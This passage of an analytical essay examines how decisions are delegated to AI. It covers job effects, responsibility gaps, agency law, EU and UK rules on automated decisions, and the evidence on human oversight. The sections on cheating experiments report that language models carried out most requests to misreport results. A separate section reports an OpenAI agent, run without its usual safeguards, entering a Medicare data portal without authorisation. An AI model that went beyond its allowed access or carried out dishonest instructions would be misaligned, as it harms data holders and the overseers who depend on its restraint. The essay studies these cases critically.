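An employer that delegates work to an algorithm may also no longer need a person to do it. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published a report on American white-collar work. According to Axios's summary, *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to hires that employers never made rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

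The fall of 700,000 is a count, whereas the 1.5 million depends on an assumption about how fast white-collar work would otherwise have grown. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from other causes. American interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both would have reduced hiring in much the same jobs as AI, at about the same time. The report is good evidence that office work has become harder to get, but weak evidence of how much of this is due to AI.

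Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) come closer to isolating the effects of AI in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as accounting and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average. Their pay and hours changed no differently from other workers', and the data ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two.

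Humlum and Vestergaard compared AI users with non-users over the same period, so a general slump in hiring could not easily have distorted their results. Their data ended in 2024, however, when most people used AI as a chatbot and few could hand it a whole day's work. Today's agents can often finish software tasks of that length. The Danish result is therefore a reason not to blame AI for everything that happened to office jobs in 2023 and 2024, but it is weak evidence about AI's effect on those jobs in 2026.

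*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) suggests that young workers may lose out first. It uses American payroll records to compare jobs within the same firms, which removes much of the effect of a bad year at a particular company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This is better evidence of an effect of AI than a national trend would be, though something else could still have reduced junior jobs in those occupations.

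Young people who never get a first job are also badly placed to object. A worker who loses a job knows who made the decision and may be able to challenge it. When a company decides not to create a job, the graduate who might have filled it gets no notice, has nobody to appeal to, and may not know that AI had anything to do with it.

### Applicants whom human gatekeepers turned away

Automation can also reduce exclusion. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that limiting officials' discretion protects minorities, because officials have biases they may not notice. Zarsky suggests that some unease about automated profiling comes from a privileged majority that expects human officials to favour it. Danaher does not endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful design could make some procedures fairer.

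In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested several algorithms on past applications to a large American company. A conventional algorithm favoured applicants who resembled people the company had hired before. The applicants it selected were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters had picked for interview, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. Another version gave extra credit to applicants from backgrounds the company knew little about. Its selections were also more likely to be hired than the recruiters' picks, and they were more diverse.

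The study measured applicants' quality by whether the company would have hired them, so any bias in the final interviews would carry over into the results. It also had to estimate how applicants who were never interviewed would have done. Still, it shows that the same technology can narrow or widen access to work, depending on what the employer tells it to look for. An employer that interviews only familiar kinds of applicant never finds out how good the others are, so its records will keep appearing to justify ignoring them.

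## Who answers for a delegated decision?

When a delegated decision does harm, people expect somebody to explain it, put it right and take any blame. D'Agostino and Durante foresaw that this would be difficult, because a person decides to act and a machine then produces consequences that the person may never have intended. Responsibility was fairly easy to trace in Robodebt because officials chose to average people's pay and the program did as they chose. It is harder to trace when a system learns or plans its own steps, because the system can do things that nobody chose.

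### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Suppose a firm's invoice software keeps learning from the payments that staff approve, and after six months it starts paying a fraudster whose invoices look like a regular supplier's. Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
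2. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can do so.
3. People will go on using such machines, because they are too useful to give up.
4. Some machines will therefore do harm for which nobody is responsible.

The first premise is too strict. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but he is responsible because he chose to let it loose. Similarly, the firm chose to let its software pay invoices without anyone checking them. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, also hold that delegating to a machine remains the human's own act, though they think it complicates responsibility. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further, comparing AI with artificial servants such as the Golem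 of Jewish legend and placing responsibility "unambiguously in human actors and institutions". Its conclusion doesn't depend on the legends, which are weak evidence about machine learning.

This reply narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the firm tested its software thoroughly and capped the payments, it may have done nothing wrong even though a supplier lost money. The law can set out in advance who pays in such cases. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for injuries even if the keeper was careful, and a legislature could treat some software the same way. A firm can also name a manager who must answer for each system it uses.

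Such rules settle who pays more easily than who deserves blame. Danaher argued in 2016 that robots could open a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody is a fitting target. The gap hardly matters for a misdirected payment, but Danaher feared that after a death people would look for a scapegoat.

### Imperfect delegation

Often several people are responsible, but none of them can give a satisfactory account of what happened. Loi and Spielkamp explain this by comparing real delegation with an ideal in which everything the machine does serves the person's goal as intended, and the person understands how relying on the machine affects her own beliefs. She then remains fully responsible for the machine's actions as well as her own. They call delegation that falls short of this ideal "imperfect" and describe three forms of it.

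One form is distributed responsibility. A personnel officer uses software that rates job applicants from their CVs. Her training was poor, her managers want her to use the software for every vacancy, and she has no time to read the CVs herself. If the software rates people unfairly, she is only partly responsible, and it is unclear whom to punish.

In induced acceptance, people accept a system because the alternatives are worse, even though its goals differ from theirs. For example, a woman joins a social network because all her friends use it. She wants company, but the network's designers want her to keep looking at the screen, and she might have had a better time meeting her friends outside. The personnel officer is in this position too, since her employer has more or less imposed the software on her.

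The last form is acceptance through ignorance. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a man on a dating app who signs a consent form for an experiment without understanding it. The experiment gives him the worst match the app can find, and she turns out to be the right partner because his idea of the ideal partner was misguided. He is happy with the result, but he had no real control over it, since he would have rejected her if he had known how the app chose her.

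Accountability requires more than a responsible person. Loi and Spielkamp say that this person must also be able and willing to give reasons, that somebody must be entitled to ask for them, and that some sanction must be possible, even if it is only blame or lost business. The personnel officer could honestly say that she used the software because it seemed fair and accurate, but that is a poor answer if, without her knowing, the software was never suitable for the vacancy. Her managers or the software's developer could say more, but a rejected applicant may be entitled only to her explanation.

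Loi and Spielkamp stress that none of this requires an opaque system. Robodebt is an example, since its arithmetic was simple. Loi and Spielkamp recommend openness to the public, to auditors or to both. But the 16 guidelines on public-sector AI that they examined were unclear about what auditors are entitled to see and what auditors should try to achieve.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused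 more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

A more recent death shows how hard it can be to tell a crumple zone from ordinary fault. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

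Vasquez could have watched the road, so she bears some of the blame. But Uber had given her a tedious job that people are known to do badly, and it had much more control over the car's design than she did. Blame should be roughly proportional to control. By that standard, the main problem with the outcome is that no one besides Vasquez faced a criminal penalty.

### Do people cheat more through a machine?

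Nobody wanted the harms discussed so far, but people may also use a machine to do what they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this.

In the first, 597 people in the United States played a game that paid one cent for each point they reported across ten die rolls. Everyone had the same rolls, which totaled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The rest delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

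| Who reported, and how participants instructed the program | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was much the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can benefit from cheating without having to tell the program to lie.

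The 15% needs careful interpretation, however, because the dial had seven settings and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. People who picked a setting at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time, and some who chose a middle setting may have been compromising between two goals that both sounded reasonable. The drop to 75% with explicit rules needs a different explanation, because people in that condition had to spell out the lie. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop.

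In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human delegates and language models. By their own account, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not clearly ask for more of it from machines. The delegates, however, responded very differently. Human delegates were paid to comply, but many refused to cheat. In a second game, the tax game, people declared income from a small job, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, while the models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

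Adding a warning to the models' instructions reduced cheating. The most effective warning was an outright ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. This limits the approach, because developers cannot foresee every kind of cheating and write a ban for each, and users who want to cheat are unlikely to add the ban themselves.

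The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may refuse more or less often, so the compliance rates are mainly of historical interest. The findings about the people giving instructions will probably hold for longer, but those people could gain only 25 cents, so the findings may not apply to large frauds.

Matthias treated the gap between what people intend and what machines do as a problem for everyone involved, but these experiments suggest that some people find it convenient. If the law excused anyone who had not explicitly asked for the wrongdoing, it would reward vague instructions. It would be better to hold someone who tells a program to maximise profit responsible for any obvious method it uses, including dishonest ones.

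### Agency law without a legal agent

The law has long had rules for people who act through others. A shop that employs a buyer must pay for the stock the buyer orders, provided that the shop gave the buyer authority or led the seller to think it had. The buyer must follow the shop's instructions, take care and put the shop's interests first.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this law to AI. It gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, when it must report back or ask for consent, and whether it may pass some of the work to other agents. Courts have answered similar questions about human agents for generations, so a legislature or company writing rules for AI agents could draw on those answers.

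But American law defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot give legal consent, and the user cannot sue it for disloyalty. Employers are usually liable for an employee's actions only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and courts have no settled way to decide whether a program was careless or malicious. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast, in great numbers and for reasons nobody can interpret.

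Courts can sometimes avoid the difficulty by treating the software as part of the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man had bought a ticket after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

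The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound. Air Canada used the chatbot to speak to customers on its behalf, and the airline could correct the chatbot far more easily than a customer could check it. The case could be decided without asking what the chatbot intended, but that question becomes a problem when an offence depends on intention. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose 2024 article Kolt cites, call AI programs "risky agents without intentions" and would hold the people who make and use them to a standard of reasonable care.

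### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

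Documents that the government later gave to parliament show who learned of the breach, and when:

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security team notices the email |
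| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |

SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported on 24 September that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had made the breach public. The news took about 92 days to reach his office. OpenAI told no one in the government for the first 83 days, though its own security team knew for at least 29 of them.

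The responsibility gap is relevant to the breach but not to the delay. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that a question about medical spending would lead to this portal. But people there decided to run a capable agent without its usual safeguards, and the risk that it would go somewhere it shouldn't was easier to foresee than the particular target. The delay was entirely the result of human conduct, because OpenAI's staff had the facts and told nobody in Canberra for four weeks. Deciding who should answer for that doesn't require a theory of machine autonomy.

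OpenAI has answered in the sense of giving an account. It apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 September. It also named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed, as *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon promised immediate notification in future and a review of agent tests back to November 2025, and he supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

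Nobody appears to have been charged or fined over the Medicare breach. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks*, a law firm's general guide, says that under Australia's Criminal Code the prosecution must prove that a person intended the unauthorised access, which could be difficult if the AI acted on its own. In November a reporter asked Prime Minister Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, and he did not answer directly.

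*Moffatt* is little help here, because the agent was not dealing with Services Australia on OpenAI's behalf and the direct damage was small. The experiments on cheating don't fit well either, since there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to break in. The clearest failure concerns what Loi and Spielkamp call entitlement. The Australian government had no established right to a prompt report, so it depended on OpenAI's willingness to send one.

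The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faulted the government's procedures, rather than the staff who checked the inbox. The government had designed those procedures for malicious attacks, so they were poorly suited to recognising an incident like this one. The review expected more such incidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile revealed comparable ones outside Australia, and it recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents within a fixed time.

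The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. As Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it, a company would commit the offence if an AI model it had developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The government has accepted the review's recommendations and plans a regulator that could penalise companies for slow notification. Legislation is due in 2027.

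The proposed offence would assign responsibility in advance, much as the critics of the responsibility gap recommend. Its effect would depend heavily on what courts accept as reasonable steps, especially while AI companies know far more than anyone else about which steps are possible. The offence would probably not apply to the June breach, because criminal laws seldom cover acts committed before they were passed.

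## What limits do the law and human oversight set, and do they work?

Liability rules mostly take effect after harm has occurred. Lawmakers can also limit delegation beforehand, and in Europe they have done so in three ways. They forbid machines to make certain decisions alone, require human oversight of certain systems, and allow automation as long as people can challenge the result. All three depend on someone being able to spot a bad decision and change it, which people often fail to do.

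### Decisions that a machine may not make alone

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of a website that automatically refuses someone credit.

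An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice interprets it the same way, so the ban applies even if nobody invokes it.

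European data protection authorities don't let a company avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "confirm" all day. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role had been much more than symbolic.

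A decision can also be split between two companies. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and banks use the scores to decide on loans. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, called the rest a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

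The judgment closes a gap that could have left the woman without an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score and SCHUFA denied deciding anything. However, the court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores clearly draws on them strongly, but one that refuses 60% could argue that its staff decide.

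In February 2025 the court ruled on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that the agency might explain how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with another €150 of monthly income. If the agency claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

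This kind of explanation helps people find wrong entries in their files, but it is less useful to people who think the method is unfair.

### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would replace the right in Article 22 with a list of cases where organisations may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. This second change probably matters more in practice, because a human could make nearly any decision about a loan or a phone contract.

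The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, kept the prohibition in its drafts but accepted the change on contracts. Its April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes this as a compromise that several delegations had demanded. Its May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

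None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks can begin only when the European Parliament has a position too. Earlier that month, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart. Until the two institutions reach a deal, Article 22 applies in its original form.

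Other parts of the package could affect people's ability to challenge a decision. Uber drivers have used their right to request their data to defend themselves at work, as Turki (2026) notes in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

### Systems that must have human oversight

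The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build and use AI systems more than individual decisions. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features, two qualified people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

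Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank therefore cannot comply with the Act just by buying software with a good override button.

The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Car insurance is not on it, so Article 14 does not require anyone to oversee a program that charges drivers more because they have less schooling.

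The oversight rules don't apply yet, even to the systems on the list. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to delay them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices, according to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies. The Act also generally exempts systems already in use when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly, so companies have a reason to launch early.

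### Automation with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now let a machine make a significant decision alone in most circumstances, without having to show that a contract requires it or that the person consented. Stricter conditions still apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records.

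In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Much of the protection depends on what counts as meaningful, which ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, without a new Act.

### One loan refusal under both sets of rules

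Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of 10,000 euros or pounds to replace her car. The bank's program gets her score from a credit agency and refuses her within seconds because the score is 540 and the minimum is 600. She has just moved house, and the agency has confused her with a previous tenant who left bills unpaid.

| Question | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| May the program refuse her without a human? | Only if this is necessary for the contract, a law authorises it, or she explicitly consented | Usually, unless the decision relies on sensitive data |
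| What can she demand afterwards? | An explanation, a chance to put her case, human intervention and a way to contest the refusal | Much the same |
| What if an employee approves the refusal? | The agency's score may still count as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it | The rules on automated decisions don't apply to the bank if the employee's involvement was meaningful |
| Must a trained person oversee the scoring system? | From 2 December 2027, if it is an AI system | No equivalent rule |

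The main difference between the EU and British rules on loans is that the EU requires the bank to fit one of the exceptions before it automates. The bank would probably argue that it cannot handle thousands of applications a day without a program, and a regulator might reply that bank staff used to do so. The Council's drafts would settle this argument in the bank's favour and bring the EU's rule much closer to the British one.

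British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. EU borrowers should have further protection under a consumer credit directive that member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. It lets them ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision.

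In either place, an employee reviews the woman's complaint. If he sees only the score and has two minutes, he will probably confirm the refusal. If he can open the agency's file, he may notice that the unpaid bills date from before she moved in. Both legal systems give her a right to this review, but neither can guarantee that he will find the mistake.

### Do human overseers catch mistakes?

Ben Green doubts that human oversight policies work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from various countries. Some restrict decisions that are solely automated, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful. He found that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them.

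Green argues that such policies can even make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a controversial program by saying that an official always has the last word, and if the program does harm, the agency and the software company can blame the official. Green supports this claim with reasoning and examples more than measurement, so it is hard to say how often agencies would have dropped a bad program if they couldn't have promised oversight.

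The evidence on automation bias is stronger. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that alerted them to problems. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the problems it missed, whereas students without it noticed 97% of the same problems.

Wrong advice from an algorithm can mislead even experienced professionals. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 45%.

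Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. This is a problem for Article 14, because a bank employee who reviews scores one at a time is unlikely to notice that the system treats one group worse.

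Overseers also reject good advice. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges decided less accurately than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. In earlier experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people who saw an algorithm make a mistake became less willing to use it, even when it still outperformed them.

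A little arithmetic shows how an attentive reviewer can do harm. Suppose a bank's program decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 wrong. An employee reverses 80 of the decisions, of which 30 were wrong and 50 were right. The number of errors is now

$$100 - 30 + 50 = 120$$

If all errors are equally bad, the review helps only when more than half of the reversed decisions were wrong. If an employee reverses nothing, there are still 100 errors, but the bank can tell customers that a human checked every decision.

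Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. So as AI systems improve, it may make less sense to add a human reviewer just to raise accuracy. A reviewer may still be useful in other ways, such as hearing someone's side of the story.

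### How people supervise coding agents

These studies mostly concern single recommendations, but an AI agent that writes software may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Its user can approve each one, or let it work and interrupt if something looks wrong. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

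Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions (human in the loop) to monitoring them (human on the loop).

That is plausible, but the figures don't show that the monitoring works. Someone who no longer approves actions in advance can correct them only by interrupting, so interruptions should rise. A user may also interrupt to add a forgotten detail. To know whether experienced users supervise better, Anthropic would have to count the harmful actions that each group let through. People who continue for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or had easier projects, from the start.

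Asking for approval every time can wear down the user's attention. In a 2026 article about a new permission mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But if one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a user sees 100 a day, he will meet a dangerous one about every ten days, after approving some 930 others, and few people would still be reading closely by then.

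The agent can take over part of the supervision by asking when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This helps when an instruction is ambiguous, but an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask.

Coding is also a fairly forgiving setting for learning to supervise an agent. Programmers can run tests, compare versions and usually undo a change, and they chose to use the agent. The woman with the loan application has none of these advantages, and the employee who reviews her case may never find out whether he was right.

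### When oversight does work

Defenders of human oversight reply that many of these overseers lacked what they needed to do the job. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) propose that effective oversight requires four things of the overseer: enough power over the system and its effects, enough understanding of the situation, the self-control to act on that understanding, and the right intentions. A bank employee who has two minutes per case and a manager who dislikes reversals lacks at least the power and the understanding.

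The best support for this reply comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child neglect, and a program gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) recalculated the scores and found that workers were more likely to go against the program when the displayed score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. The workers could judge the score using the family's records and what the caller said, and they had the authority to disagree with it.

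The study of bail judges also offers some support. The remaining 10% of judges improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. Courts that could identify such judges in advance could let them override the algorithm more often than their colleagues.

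Accountability and timing can help too. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000), students who expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors with an automated aid. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to stop and think, for instance by making their own decision before seeing the advice. Participants liked these designs less, so a company that wants popular software may leave them out.

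Training has a more mixed record. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, while the others, whose advice had no planted errors, scored 85%. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, but the training clearly did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 requires is probably not enough to prevent it.

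Human review takes a lot of time. If a bank refuses 300 applications a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all takes 100 hours, or the full working day of 12 or 13 employees. The bank could review only the refusals that people contest, which would take 10 hours if one in ten did so. But applicants who don't know their rights, or who assume that the computer must be right, would get no review, as happened to many of the people caught up in Robodebt.

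Green proposes that before agencies adopt a program, they should have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan. Organisations could keep collecting such evidence after adoption. Airports already insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. A bank could slip files with known errors, such as a previous tenant's debts, into its reviewers' work and count how many they catch. Such a test would measure meaningful involvement far better than a signature does, but neither the EU nor the UK requires one.

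### Decisions that nobody may delegate

Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *The Non-Delegable Core* that some functions of government must stay under human authority, however capable AI becomes, because democratic legitimacy requires it. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) place a decision in this non-delegable core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. Their examples include decisions on bail, welfare and child protection. A private bank's refusal of a car loan would probably fall outside the core.

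For these decisions, a human has to be "constitutively present in the act of deciding", not just review the output afterwards. In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues argue instead that somebody must bear responsibility for such a decision, and that a machine cannot. They avoid relying on what machines lack because machines may improve.

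Engin and colleagues also describe a paradox that fits the experiments on oversight. The better a system performs, the stronger the pressure to defer to it, and the less anyone can usefully second-guess it. They conclude that institutions must keep humans in charge by design. But the paradox is also a problem for this proposal, because if an official can hardly judge the system's advice, her presence may become the formality they want to avoid.

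Some harms appear only when many decisions are taken together. No single decision to remove or demote a social media post is likely to meet the four criteria, but millions of them can shape what a society gets to discuss. For such cases, Engin and colleagues call for an institution that continuously monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it, because involving a person in every decision would be impossible and would not reveal the pattern.

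They reject the suggestion that people who wrote the machine's rules have already made the decisions because, they say, nobody can adequately specify decisions in the core in advance. This is true of decisions that meet their fourth criterion, but not obviously of those that meet only one or more of the other three. A state pension may well involve a fundamental right, yet checking whether someone has turned 66 takes no moral judgment. The core would be easier to defend if it included only decisions that require moral judgment and also meet one of the other criteria. They also reject using one AI to oversee another, because that only adds a step before somebody has to take responsibility.

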